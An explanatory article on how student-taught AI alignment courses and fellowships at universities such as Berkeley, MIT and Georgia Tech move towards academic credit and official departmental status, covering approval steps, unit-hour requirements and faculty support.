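# How student-taught AI alignment courses become official departmental offerings

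## Forms of student teaching on alignment, and what makes a course official

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the field that studies it. The problem becomes harder as systems act more on their own, because a system working toward a goal over many steps may pursue the wrong one, or reach the right one in a way nobody wanted. Researchers study, among other things, how to train models on human feedback, how models work internally, and how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers misuse and accidents. Most student groups use it in their names, though much of what they teach is alignment.

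At many universities, students taught alignment before any department did. Faculty-taught courses were still rare in winter 2024, when the instructor of a new graduate course wrote in *About This Course* that, to their knowledge, major universities had previously run only four regular alignment courses, three of them less than six months old. The instructor thought this was likely because the field had developed mostly outside academia, and many of its founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers found hard to absorb or judge. A student who read this material online in their spare time could know it better than a machine learning professor did.

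Departments were short of teachers too. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports a preliminary survey by the Computing Research Association, an American body for computing departments. In it, 95 percent of respondents named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to offering more AI courses, and only 34 percent had offered more than two distinct undergraduate AI courses in 2023–24. Only 56 of the 149 units invited sent in data, and the survey covered AI, machine learning and robotics in general, so it bears on alignment indirectly. Still, a department that cannot staff another section of machine learning is unlikely to have someone free to teach a newer, less familiar subject like alignment.

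Students needed much less to start. *AI safety university groups*, an early post for organisers, recommended a ready-made public curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals and described such reading groups as fairly straightforward to set up. Several student groups had just tried it, and the post concluded from their experience that such a programme could attract dozens of participants. Students without the time to run one could advertise another group's online programme.

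### The usual forms

The simplest form is the reading group, which meets regularly to discuss papers, offers no credit and often has no fixed end. Some of the best-known student groups, including those at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, began this way. Reading groups tend to be small. At the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026), a student group, the reading group for graduate students averaged about eight people in 2025–26, about five of whom came regularly.

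An introductory fellowship has more structure. It is a non-credit programme of about six to eight weekly discussions, run by a student group for people new to the subject, and it carries no salary or post. The Brown AI Safety Team, at Brown University, runs a typical technical fellowship, which meets in person for two hours a week over eight weeks. Participants spend about one hour reading and one hour in discussion, and the team expects no work outside the meeting. The first session covers current trends in AI and why safety matters. Participants who need to refresh their machine learning can work through optional introductory videos and articles beforehand. The team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) sets out a separate course on regulation and government in the same two-hour format. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), describes a similar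 programme of small sections that meet for eight weeks, also with nothing assigned between meetings.

Brown's eight meetings total sixteen hours. The University of California requires at least 45 hours of work for one unit of credit, according to Berkeley's *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses*, so a fellowship like Brown's is a little over a third of the smallest credit course there. It also differs from a credit course in purpose, because the Brown team presents the programme as a first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research, which is a recruiting aim as much as a teaching one.

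Participants can leave a fellowship before it ends, and many do. At Georgia Tech, the technical cohorts ended 2025–26 at about half their starting size, while the policy cohorts kept about 85 percent. The organisers say many participants stopped doing the reading or stopped coming, and they are considering moving the reading back into the meetings, as at Brown. The organisers can also admit whomever they choose. Of the roughly 58 people they accepted to the technical programme in the autumn, only 18 were undergraduates, and 13 were not students.

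A student-taught course may also carry academic credit. Students plan the syllabus and lead the class, and a faculty sponsor, who doesn't have to teach any of it, takes formal responsibility. Berkeley has a long-standing system for such classes, called DeCals, and the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative says it runs one.

Students can also earn credit for a reading group that staff lead. *AI Interpretability* (Fithian, Holliday and Richardson, 2026) describes one that met at Berkeley on Fridays in spring 2026 to study interpretability, the attempt to understand the inner workings of trained models. Two of the organisers were faculty members, in statistics and philosophy, and the third was a doctoral student. Each week a member presented for 45 minutes, and a discussion followed. A limited number of students could enrol for two units, which they earned by attending regularly, taking part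 and completing a group project. To someone attending, this might look much like a student reading group, but staff are responsible for it.

### How many student groups there are

By late 2024, organisers put the number of university AI safety groups worldwide at about 70, up from nearly none a few years earlier. Most later figures come from Kairos, a nonprofit that mentors and funds student organisers. In early 2025 it wrote of a network of about 50 groups, a lower figure that probably reflects a stricter definition rather than a fall in the number of groups. By autumn 2025 it was describing growth "from a few dozen to nearly 100", and its *Head of Groups* (2026), a job notice from September 2026, repeats those words. Nearly 100 is therefore the best figure for 2026, but it may be a year old.

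Other figures also suggest growth, but they are not conclusive. Kairos (2026) reports that its programme for group organisers grew from 15 people a semester to more than 100, though one group can have several organisers. Funding has helped, and Kairos has $9.5 million to spend on these groups over two years. Yet even in the United States, only 37 of the top 100 universities had a group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring* (July 2026). Kairos has a reason to report growth, while the Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds to recruit founders for new groups, has a reason to report gaps. Neither figure measures teaching, since one group may run two fellowships a year while another offers a few talks and a mailing list.

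### Steps towards official status

A course is official when it carries credit and its instructor of record, the person the university lists as responsible for the course and its grades, holds a university appointment and actually teaches it. The university can still easily drop an official course, which needs several more steps after its first class for credit to gain a lasting place. Practice varies, but the decisions are usually made as follows.

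| Step | Who usually decides | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Academic credit | A faculty sponsor and the department, often with a curriculum committee | Units towards a degree, sometimes for one term only |
| An instructor whom the university appoints | The department, through its chair | Teaching and grading that no longer depend on student volunteers |
| A special-topics number | The department, with a committee or administrative office | A quick start, for a limited number of offerings |
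| A permanent number | Curriculum committees of the department, college and university | A catalogue entry that another instructor can take up |
| A place in degree requirements | The department and curriculum committees | Steady enrolment, and a reason to keep finding a teacher |
| A funded post or programme | A dean or provost, often with an outside funder | Staff time set aside for the subject |

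Credit alone gives a student-taught course little standing. At Berkeley, the sponsor, the department chair and a committee of the Academic Senate review each such course again every semester, and the only grades are pass and not pass. UC Berkeley's *Academic Policies* for 2022–23 allowed at most 16 units of group study, field study and independent study combined to count towards a bachelor's degree.

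A special-topics course runs under a reusable number whose subject changes from term to term, so a department can start one without getting a permanent course approved. Universities want this to be temporary. The University of Alabama's *Special Topics Courses* policy allows departments to use these courses to test demand, but not to keep repeating the same content to avoid the approval process. Grand Valley State University's *Special Topics Courses Policies* lists growing student interest as a legitimate reason to offer one, which may give student organisers an opening. Neither policy was written with alignment in mind, but a new alignment course would have to follow similar rules.

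How long a course can remain a special topic varies by institution. California State University San Marcos's *Guide for Proposing a Special Topic Course* (2023) allows two offerings, after which the department must make the course permanent or discontinue it. Grand Valley allows three, but the department must submit a new-course proposal to offer the third. Drexel University's *Special Topics Courses* policy gives two years as the typical span. Kenyon College's *Special Topics Courses* page describes a single offering as the norm before a department proposes a permanent course, with an exception for cases such as a visiting professor who will not return. Kenyon also leaves special-topics courses out of its catalogue, so students would not find an alignment course there if it were offered as a special topic.

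A permanent course has its own catalogue number and title, and the department can keep offering it with other instructors after the person who designed it leaves. More people have to approve it. The University of Memphis's *Curricular Procedures* set a general guideline of three special-topics offerings in five years, after which the course goes to the curriculum councils of the department, the college and the university in turn.

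A course generally becomes a degree requirement only after it has a permanent number. Alabama lets special-topics courses count as electives but not as required courses, San Marcos does not list them as required for any programme, and Drexel requires the provost's approval before one can serve as a degree requirement. An elective with a permanent number can still go untaught for years if nobody volunteers, but a department has to find someone to teach a compulsory course.

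The steps need not come in this order. Georgia Tech's student group reports that more than six faculty members have verbally committed to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and that the dean of the College of Computing has given a go-ahead. The dean's decision would be near the top of the scale, although the same students say that few faculty at the university work on AI safety problems. A research centre may eventually produce courses, but it is not itself a course.

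### Three outcomes, and some hard cases

Student teaching can have three outcomes. The department takes it over when an official course continues the subject students had been teaching, with staff the university chooses. It stays parallel when students keep teaching outside the curriculum, whether or not the department also teaches the subject. It can also end, usually because the organisers graduate and no one replaces them. These outcomes apply to each class or programme separately, so a department might take over one student-taught class while a student fellowship at the same university continues in parallel. The students need not have caused a takeover, since a professor may have planned the course without ever hearing of them.

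*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) lists Barak as the instructor of a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, with four teaching fellows, so the course is plainly official. A Berkeley DeCal is harder to classify. It gives real credit and has a faculty member as instructor of record, but students do the teaching, so it doesn't meet the definition of an official course. Despite the credit, it belongs with parallel teaching for as long as it continues, because no department has undertaken to teach the subject itself.

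A doctoral student can lead either a student-taught course or an official one. Berkeley's form for student-taught courses has a box for graduate as well as undergraduate facilitators, and a doctoral student who leads a class that way, under a sponsor, is running a student-taught course. If the university appoints the same person as instructor of record, the course is official, even if the syllabus is identical. UCSB's *AI Alignment* (2026), a listing from the University of California, Santa Barbara, shows why the test should be appointment rather than rank. It names Galen Pogoncheff as instructor of a class that met twice a week in winter 2026, but gives no title. The course counts as official if the university appointed Pogoncheff to teach it, whatever the title. Rank does affect how long a course is likely to last, because doctoral students and short-term lecturers leave almost as predictably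 as undergraduates do.

It seems fair to call the Berkeley interpretability group official, because faculty chose the readings and set the terms for credit. There is a smaller doubt because its members give the presentations, but graduate seminars often work that way.

An official course that runs only once is official for that term, but it is weak evidence that the department has taken over the teaching from students, because a special-topics number lets a department try out a subject without committing to repeat it. A second offering is much stronger evidence, and a second instructor is stronger still. If the course never returns, the outcome depends on whether the students kept their fellowship going. If they did, their teaching stayed parallel to the official curriculum. If they ended it because the new course seemed to make it unnecessary, the university is left with less alignment teaching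 than it had before.

Student teaching can also restart after it has ended. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, 2026) describes the University of Pennsylvania's student group as quite active until late 2024, and the Seeding Initiative listed Penn among universities without a group in 2026. It seems reasonable to say that student teaching has ended after a full academic year without any, and Penn appears to have passed that point. In August 2026, two students about to start their second year were reviving the group, with two mentors and a place on Kairos's programme. They were still trying to regain access to the old group's email account.

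## Staying independent or seeking academic credit

A group that wants to teach alignment can run a programme independently or ask the university to give credit for it. Penn's organisers, who are starting again with very little, face this choice, and so do groups that have run fellowships for years. Starting without credit is easier because students don't need anyone's permission. Whether to seek credit later depends on what the group wants from the university and how much of that it already has.

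### What a group gains and gives up

Credit gives students a reason to make time for a course. They have to fit a fellowship around courses that count towards their degree, and it is the easiest thing to drop when exams approach. Leaving Georgia Tech's technical cohorts had no effect on students' transcripts. Students who enrol for units plan their term around the class and end up short of units if they leave. Offering credit ought to improve completion rates, though no group seems to have published rates for the same programme with and without credit.

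The university also takes on some of the practical work. Berkeley's *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses* has the faculty sponsor check that the class will have a room and materials, and the sponsor sets up the course website. Students who lead a class can't enrol in it. If the department offers independent study, they may earn units for it under the same sponsor, which is useful for an organiser who spends several hours a week preparing discussions.

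The course's reputation among faculty may matter more in the long run. To sponsor a class at Berkeley, a professor has to approve the syllabus, plan how to supervise the students and take responsibility for the grades. After a semester, at least one member of the department knows what the students teach and how well, whereas an independent group can run for years without any professor knowing this.

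The first drawback of seeking credit is having to plan the syllabus early. Berkeley asks for a weekly schedule of topics, readings and assignments in the semester before the class, and alignment syllabi go out of date quickly. MAIA's spring 2026 curriculum had a session on interpretability and evaluations that included capability tests and alignment auditing. By summer, MAIA had replaced those two topics with natural language autoencoders (a way of turning a model's internal activity into readable text), the detection of deceptive AI, and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test). An independent student group can make such a change in an afternoon. A credit class can probably make it too, since Berkeley's form has no rule against later revisions, but the students would have to take the change to their sponsor.

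Student groups also borrow from one another. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), apparently the same group as the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, adapted the draft syllabus for its policy fellowship from one by Harvard's student group and warned participants that the draft might change. If the course had a sponsor, someone would need to defend the academic value of the borrowed material. Berkeley expects the topics of a credit class to engage with scholarly literature or have a substantial creative or technical component. Most alignment topics would easily meet this standard, but a session on careers, like the one that ends MAIA's programme, would be harder to justify.

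The choice between independence and credit also depends on who the participants are. Credit is of little use to people who are not enrolled at the university, and some fellowships admit many of them. Independent groups can also choose whom to recruit. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* lists, among the things that worked early on, outreach to the most promising students with technical backgrounds, partly through the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. Courses that offer credit can also select their students. Barak's official course at Harvard required applicants to complete a "Homework Zero" to compete for a seat, according to the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).

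Outside funding can provide some of what academic credit offers. On the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy, the foundation Good Ventures records a grant of $227,000 to UC Berkeley to support BASIS. A group with that much money can pay for food and probably for a room. Staying out of the curriculum frees it from the department's rules, but it still has to satisfy the funder. According to one organiser, the funder's terms bar the groups it supports from political and lobbying activities.

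### Short timelines and slow institutions

Some organisers would say that institutional work takes too long to be worth starting. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a post that appears to date from early 2025, argues that recruiting and training people for the field "is on a deadline". Its author expects that once AI can do 99 percent of the jobs people now do remotely, it will also do alignment research, making human researchers largely obsolete. The author relied on two forecasters for the date. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra's median estimate was that this milestone was 13 years away, but she later wrote that AI was improving almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take human experts several hours. Daniel Kokotajlo's median timeline was 2027.

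If that is right, a group should concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. The post recommends selective training programmes, small gatherings and ready-made curricula. It also advises organisers who do impactful research to protect their time, because organisers have often had the most impactful careers of anyone in these groups. The post doesn't discuss academic credit, but its argument applies there too, because a permanent course may need two years of trial offerings and many of its students would be undergraduates who graduate even later.

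A commenter disagreed about the undergraduates, writing that people with little experience had often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and that over a two-year window undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students. The author found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve. The exchange removes one objection to teaching undergraduates but does not settle whether they need academic credit.

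The post itself offers a better reply. Its author thought it might be important to keep a group going even with short timelines, because capable students arrive every year, the forecasts could be wrong, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. Those are reasons to put some effort into things that last, such as a course that a department has agreed to offer. The author also considers contact with professors a high priority, and asking one to sponsor a class is a fairly natural way to begin.

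The forecasts are also dated. Kokotajlo gave the event a 19 percent chance of happening in 2025 and another 19 percent in 2026. If it happens in neither year, rescaling the rest of the distribution moves the median from 2027 to about 2032. That date is probably too late, given how fast AI has progressed since the forecast, but the shift shows how quickly a plan built around one median can need revising.

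The argument seems much stronger against permanent approval than against credit itself. A student-taught class at Berkeley needs about a semester's notice, which is tolerable even for someone who expects drastic change within three years. Spending two years on curriculum committees would be odd for such a person, unless a staff member did most of the work.

### MIT's programme without credit

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) is an example of student teaching that has stayed outside the curriculum. The group began in 2022, according to its *About MAIA*, and was still running its eight-week fellowship without credit in 2026, with an online edition that summer.

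The fellowship is the main way people join MIT AI Alignment, according to the group's *Get Involved*. Those who complete it, or have equivalent experience, can apply for membership, which the group says includes 24-hour office access, free computing power and research discussions. Members must be in the Boston area but need not belong to MIT. Membership therefore gives participants a goal other than academic credit, and gives the organisers a reason to keep control of admissions.

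MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) already has most of what a poorer group might hope to get by seeking academic credit. It claims more than 300 active members, while MIT's directory of student organisations lists 127. The difference may be people from outside MIT or members who never signed up in the directory, but either way the group is not short of members. It has funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and its parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, also supports Harvard's student group. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, is its faculty adviser.

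MIT has an official alignment course, listed in its *Spring 2026 Subjects* as *AI Alignment: Moral, Political, and Computational Foundations*. The undergraduate subject met on Thursday evenings for three hours. Its instructors were Bailey Flanigan, who works in political science and computer science, and Bernardo Zacka, a political scientist. It carried 12 units, the usual size of a full subject at MIT, and was open to all students. Students took part in seminar discussions and completed periodic problem sets, short response papers and a research project.

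The official course and the fellowship both deal with alignment, but a student could take both with little repetition. Flanigan and Zacka's course covers whose values an AI system should follow and how to find out what those values are. It compares decisions by bureaucracies with decisions by AI, and examines how well technical methods capture people's considered judgments. MAIA's sessions cover deception, power-seeking, the control of untrusted models and interpretability, along with some law and policy. The two come closest in MAIA's session on outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the goals people intend and the goals they manage to specify.

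Nothing documents a link between the course and MAIA, the student group. *C42 AI Alignment*, the MIT computing college's page for the course, doesn't mention the group. The political theory in the syllabus suggests that the course grew out of its instructors' research, though students may have influenced it in ways a catalogue wouldn't record. By the definitions used here, MAIA's teaching is parallel, and would be even if the two syllabuses matched.

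The official course came, a little surprisingly, from political science. Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor of computer science at MIT, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, a research group there, but lists no course on his home page. MIT's *Courses offered in Fall-2026*, the electrical engineering and computer science department's list as of May, has no subject with "alignment" or "AI safety" in its title. Flanigan and Zacka's course is a spring subject, so its absence from the fall list doesn't mean the department has dropped it. Some alignment teaching also appears under other names, such as a graduate subject on cryptography and machine learning that covered strategies for robustness and alignment in spring 2026.

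Harvard and MIT let their students register for each other's courses, and the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* invited MIT students to apply for Barak's class at Harvard. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, two Harvard students and an MIT senior, took it together. Chooi was helping to run Harvard's student group at the time and hoped the class would cover threat models he had overlooked. A student organiser can evidently want an official course for its content while continuing to teach outside the curriculum.

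MAIA could probably have sought credit. Each January, MIT holds a short term in which students teach many of the subjects. MIT's *IAP 2026 Subjects* lists 17 credit subjects from the same department with a sponsor who was not one of the instructors. They carried three or six units and were pass/fail. None was about alignment, but several were close to it, including one on building large language models from scratch and another on networks of AI agents. Nobody has documented whether MAIA ever proposed a credit subject, so a refusal is possible. But because the group had a faculty adviser and the department had so many precedents, it seems more likely that MAIA chose to stay independent than that it tried and failed to get credit.

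### Four routes to credit

A group that wants credit has four main routes, which differ most in how much control the students keep. They keep the most in a student-taught course with a faculty sponsor, and less in a staff-led reading group like Berkeley's.

Independent study is the smallest arrangement for earning credit. At Georgia Tech, graduate students can get credit for work under a professor in electrical and computer engineering. According to Georgia Tech's *Special Problems* (2026), the student or a small group sets the scope in consultation with the instructor. Three or four students who wanted to study alignment together could earn credit this way without designing a course, if they found a willing professor.

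A special-topics course comes closest to official status and gives students the least control. The department appoints an instructor who decides the content, and students can only make suggestions.

In the table below, the time for a student-taught course is based on a written rule at Berkeley. The other times are estimates and will vary by department.

| Route | Who must approve | Time before the first class | Who controls the syllabus | If the organiser leaves |
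|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-taught course with a sponsor | Sponsor, department chair and, at Berkeley, an Academic Senate committee | About one semester | Students draft it and the sponsor approves it | New students must take over and keep or find a sponsor |
| Staff-led reading group with units | The staff organisers and their department | Perhaps a few weeks, if the department has a suitable number | Staff, with suggestions from members | Continues if another member of staff takes over |
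| Independent study | One supervising instructor, under department rules | Perhaps a few weeks | Student and instructor together | Usually ends with the project |
| Special-topics course | The department, often with a committee or office | One term or more | The instructor | The department must find another instructor or let it lapse |

The student-taught course looks the most fragile of these, because both the teachers and the sponsor can leave, but it can last a long time. MASLAB, a robotics course in MIT's January term, has run for more than 25 years. In 2026 it had five listed instructors, apparently students, and a professor as sponsor. Its own subject number and annual competition give each new set of teachers something definite to inherit. An alignment discussion class would have less to hand on, unless the organisers wrote down how to run it.

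### Berkeley's approval procedure

Berkeley's rules for student-taught courses are unusually well documented, so they give a fair idea of what seeking credit involves. They apply to courses numbered 98 (lower division) and 198 (upper division), which departments use for group study. The steps below come from the *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses* and its attached checklists.

1. In the semester before the class, the students find a faculty sponsor, who will be the instructor of record. They also ask the department's staff about local requirements. The department must already have permission to offer courses under these numbers.
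2. Anyone leading such a course for the first time attends a workshop on teaching. Some departments make returning leaders repeat the training.
3. The students write a syllabus with a schedule for each week, the learning outcomes, the teaching methods and the weight of each assignment. Attendance alone cannot earn credit. The class must include readings that place the subject in an academic context, and a paper or project.
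4. They fill in a worksheet that multiplies hours per week by number of weeks for meetings, reading, writing and research. The total determines the units, and the syllabus has to support the hours claimed.
5. The sponsor writes a letter on departmental letterhead. It answers five questions in a sentence or two each: how the sponsor knows the students, how the sponsor helped develop the syllabus, what academic value the course has, whether it follows university policies, and how supervision will work.
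6. The sponsor signs the proposal and the department chair reviews it. The chair also checks that the sponsor isn't supervising more than one pass/not-pass undergraduate course that term. A dean can allow an exception.
7. The department sends the package to the Academic Senate's Committee on Courses of Instruction, at least one month before the last day of instruction. Departments usually set earlier deadlines of their own. A late proposal needs a letter of explanation from the chair or dean.

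Students can then list the class on the DeCal website. DeCal is a student organisation separate from the Senate, with its own deadlines, so a class can be approved without being listed.

The form comes with a completed example for a two-unit class on the television series *Supernatural* in the English department. The student who led the class finished her training in May 2024 and dated the proposal 27 November, nearly ten weeks before the first meeting on 3 February 2025. Her sponsor had known her for one semester and planned to check in weekly. None of this looks very difficult, so an alignment group with a clear syllabus should be able to meet the same standard if it starts early enough.

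The sponsor's commitment is the more serious obstacle. Berkeley tells sponsors that they have "the same level of obligation as for the courses you teach", including responsibility for complaints and final grades. Sponsors are limited to one course per term, so a sympathetic professor may already be committed to another. The department must also submit a new form every semester, so students have to secure the sponsor's commitment again each time. A second application should be easier than the first, because the syllabus already exists and the university does not require returning leaders to retrain.

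### Berkeley's alignment DeCal and its interpretability group

The only known public record of Berkeley's alignment DeCal is a short profile in which the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative says it holds "a Decal course and research program". The profile gives no dates, units, sponsor or enrolment. The DeCal very probably existed, since the group has little reason to invent a class, but the record doesn't show how often it ran or whether anyone completed it.

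The way Berkeley numbers these courses helps explain the lack of records. The 2024–25 catalogue for the School of Information, for example, has a single entry for lower-division group study, worth one to four units. Students may repeat it without restriction because the subject changes from semester to semester. The entry shows that the number was in use in autumn 2022, autumn 2024 and spring 2025, but not what anyone taught under it. An alignment class could run under such a number without its subject appearing in the catalogue. The Academic Senate keeps copies of proposals on file, so someone at Berkeley could probably find the missing details by asking.

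The same lack of records could trouble a group seeking a permanent course. Three semesters of enrolment figures and a list of completed projects would give it evidence of demand to show a department, which would otherwise have to take the group's word. Student organisers who get credit for their courses would do well to publish the basic facts each term.

Similar schemes elsewhere have not provided a better example. Students at Carnegie Mellon teach their own classes through a scheme called StuCo, but a search for a StuCo class on alignment found nothing. Old listings for student-taught classes tend to disappear, so this is only weak evidence that there has never been one.

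Berkeley's spring 2026 interpretability reading group left a much fuller record, because Fithian and colleagues published its dates, readings, requirements and organisers. The group read one or two papers a week, first on the purpose of interpretability, then on particular methods, and finally on the limits of those methods. Members did not need research experience in the field, but the organisers expected them to be comfortable with technical papers.

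A few members could enrol for two units of credit through a section of Statistics 298, and only those who did had to complete the group project. Everyone else could come just for the discussion. This arrangement avoided several of the problems described above. People who couldn't use units could still attend, only those earning credit had extra work, and the organisers kept the right to revise the reading list to suit the members. The undergraduate proposal form would not have applied, because it covers only courses numbered 98 and 198.

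The interpretability group depended on having faculty who wanted to run it. Its two faculty organisers, Will Fithian and Wes Holliday, also organise Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students that runs a speaker series and reading groups. The third organiser was a doctoral student who will presumably leave within a few years, but the group could continue without him. The alignment DeCal gave students more freedom, but the interpretability group probably has the better chance of still existing in five years.

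### How much work a unit requires

A typical fellowship is much too short for credit as it stands, since it takes 16 hours and Berkeley requires 45 for one unit. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, plans a programme of 12 to 16 hours, with eight sessions of an hour and a half to two hours and no required reading between them.

To reach one unit, a group has to add another 29 hours per student. It can add work between meetings, meet for the whole semester, or both. Berkeley holds no regular class meetings in the fifteenth week, which leaves at most 14 weeks of meetings. The following plans illustrate how the hours could add up, and each includes the paper or project that Berkeley requires.

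| Plan | Meetings | Work between meetings | Paper or project | Total | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship as it stands | 8 × 2 = 16 hours | None | None | 16 hours | None |
| Eight weeks with homework | 8 × 2 = 16 hours | 8 × 2 = 16 hours | 13 hours | 45 hours | 1 |
| Full semester, light reading | 14 × 2 = 28 hours | 14 × 1 = 14 hours | 3 hours | 45 hours | 1 |
| Full semester with a project | 14 × 2 = 28 hours | 14 × 3 = 42 hours | 20 hours | 90 hours | 2 |

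The eight-week plan more than doubles the weekly load, to over five hours once the paper is included, and a department might not accept a class that ends halfway through the semester. The full-semester plan with light reading has a lighter weekly load, but it needs six more sessions and leaves time for only a very short paper. Moving a fellowship's existing reading out of the meetings would add hours only if the group kept the meetings at two hours and filled the freed time.

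Most of the work in the existing two-unit classes takes place outside class. The class on *Supernatural* claimed 100 hours of work, only 18 of them in class. The interpretability group scheduled 15 meetings of an hour and a half, or 22.5 hours. If its two units represented 90 hours of work, that left 67.5 hours for reading, presentations and the project, or about four and a half hours a week. This outside work is the main difference from a fellowship, whose meetings take a similar amount of time.

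Other universities count credit differently. In MIT's January term, the subject on building language models from scratch met for three hours on each of ten weekdays, 30 hours in all, and carried three units. It was advertised as requiring no work outside class. A fellowship like MAIA's already provides a little over half of those hours. A student group at MIT could plausibly turn its fellowship into a two-week January class without assigning homework, which would be impossible at Berkeley for a class of that length.

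Adding hours is risky for a programme whose participants already struggle to keep up, as they do at Georgia Tech. Credit might make students more willing to do the reading, but it might also drive away those who joined because the programme fit easily into their schedules.

The research programmes that some groups run alongside their fellowships need far fewer additions to qualify for credit. In its *Fall 2024 Projects*, BASIS offered five projects under outside mentors and generally expected participants to work at least eight to ten hours a week. Over 12 weeks that is 96 to 120 hours, enough for two units at Berkeley. Such projects still lack a faculty member to supervise and assess them, so a group whose members mainly want credit may do better to ask a professor for independent study than to expand its introductory fellowship.

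## Finding faculty support and an instructor

Every route to credit requires a member of staff to take formal responsibility for the teaching. For an official course, the department must also appoint an instructor. Students can't make that appointment, but they can do much to make it easier.

### What a department needs

No department seems to have published its conditions for taking on an alignment course. The general rules for new courses and the existing alignment courses suggest that departments want someone accountable for the grades, a subject they recognise as scholarship, evidence of demand, and a course that won't embarrass them.

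Students can't supply the first of these, though they can draft assignments and marking criteria. As at Berkeley, the person responsible for the grades doesn't have to do the teaching. In autumn 2025 two doctoral students at Georgia Tech, Andrew Rosemberg and Michael Klamkin, ran a course linking optimisation, control and machine learning, which Georgia Tech (2025) described as "student-run, faculty-graded, fully-accredited". Students gave the lectures and reviewed one another's work. The faculty mentor, Pascal Van Hentenryck, directed the institute where both organisers did their research, so they didn't have to persuade someone they had no connection to. An alignment group could copy the arrangement, though this course wasn't about alignment. Georgia Tech's *CS8001 OLA Syllabus* (2026) also lists different people as instructor of record and primary instructor for an autumn 2026 seminar.

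Faculty find it harder to recognize AI alignment as scholarship because the field grew up largely online, but students can help by choosing the readings carefully. A reading list of mostly conference papers, with an essay or two where nothing better exists, will look familiar to a computer scientist. Published student research also helps. According to a Georgia Tech news article from April 2026, members of the university's AI Safety Initiative had published 13 papers at top conferences in two years.

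Student groups have more evidence of demand than of anything else, but they need to interpret it carefully. Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, report that the Georgia Tech group received over 160 applications for its introductory fellowship in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Applying to a free programme with no homework takes less commitment than enrolling in a course, though, and the organisers estimate that fewer than a fifth of their fellows become engaged members. A department would learn more from a list of people who could register, with their degree programmes and the prerequisites they have taken. At Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form for Barak's course, which is better evidence because they were asking for places in a real class.

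The worry about reputation is mostly that a course will look like recruitment for a cause. Many student groups grew out of effective altruism groups, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Organisers disagree about whether to distance themselves from the movement, partly because of its reputation. Students can ease the worry by publishing the syllabus, naming their funders, assigning readings by critics of the field and keeping membership drives out of the classroom.

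A department that isn't ready to offer a course can still advertise a student-led seminar. Purdue (2026) used its computer science website to advertise an eight-week seminar led by senior members of the student group, with half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion each week. A notice like that takes the department almost no effort, and students can cite it when they ask for more support.

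### The consultation of 13 groups

In 2024, organisers from 13 university AI safety groups compared what had worked for them. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. Over the next two months, the people running the consultation asked groups at 11 universities to each write about two pages on their experience, and received seven documents. In August, about 15 organisers at a workshop voted on 21 claims based mainly on those documents, and discussed eight of the claims.

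The organisers who wrote up the results were "very confident" that most large groups do too little outreach to faculty, but said less about what further outreach should involve. Everyone who voted agreed that talks and panels with good speakers improve a group's standing on campus, and some thought talks could lead faculty to take AI safety more seriously.

The poll was small and included no professors. All the voters were organisers, judging claims that organisers had made. The poll didn't compare groups that had reached out to faculty with groups that hadn't, so the result is a shared impression that more outreach would help. The write-up describes all its conclusions as rough early guesses, which seems right.

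An organiser of a new group at the University of Buenos Aires said that one sympathetic faculty member sent emails on the group's behalf, vouched for it and came to most of its sessions. None of this needed a committee's approval. Someone who has attended most of a programme is also in a good position to sponsor it later.

### Georgia Tech's approach to its faculty

The Georgia Tech group was founded in 2022. Two of its organisers, Yixiong and Parv, write that no professors were actively interested in the topic, and that the group long struggled to offer research projects because it lacked qualified mentors. During 2024–25 they tried several ways to change this.

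The most unusual was a tabletop exercise, a role-play in which participants respond to an unfolding crisis. The group adapted one from AI Futures for staff without a technical background and ran it in April 2025 with the university's Model UN society. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day event in which researchers played governments and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, responding to cyberattacks and a possible biological attack. Yixiong and Parv say it was one of the few things that attracted senior faculty, "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous". They considered it most useful for people in public policy and national security. The organisers don't report that any of the senior faculty went on to supervise students or teach.

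The talks had similar results. At a campus conference on open-source software, the group argued against releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download. Someone later described the presentation as "provocative", though the organisers found most of the audience receptive. They also joined a panel on ethical AI at the annual conference of Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. The conference draws about 250 people, and the organisers say the panel gave them a way to start conversations with faculty.

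Working on a shared task achieved more. When the federal government asked for public comments on its AI strategy, the group chose about 12 people to write responses over roughly three weeks. This was the first time the group had directly involved public policy students and faculty, and the effort grew into a working group on governance.

The group also began recruiting faculty to mentor research projects, while experienced student organisers managed the day-to-day work. A call in April 2025 drew more than 30 students, and six projects ran that summer. This was the largest practical gain of the year, since the original problem had been a shortage of mentors. Mentoring is also probably the best preparation for a course, because faculty see how well the students work and only have to commit to one project.

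A year later, the university was much more supportive. In the Georgia Tech article, Tom Conte, the computing college's associate dean for research, credits the group with putting the university at the forefront of the debate about responsible AI. The article describes the group as entirely student-run, with a few faculty advisers. Some of the new connections with faculty had little to do with alignment. One first-year student met a computing faculty member through the group and began research with him on predicting protein structure.

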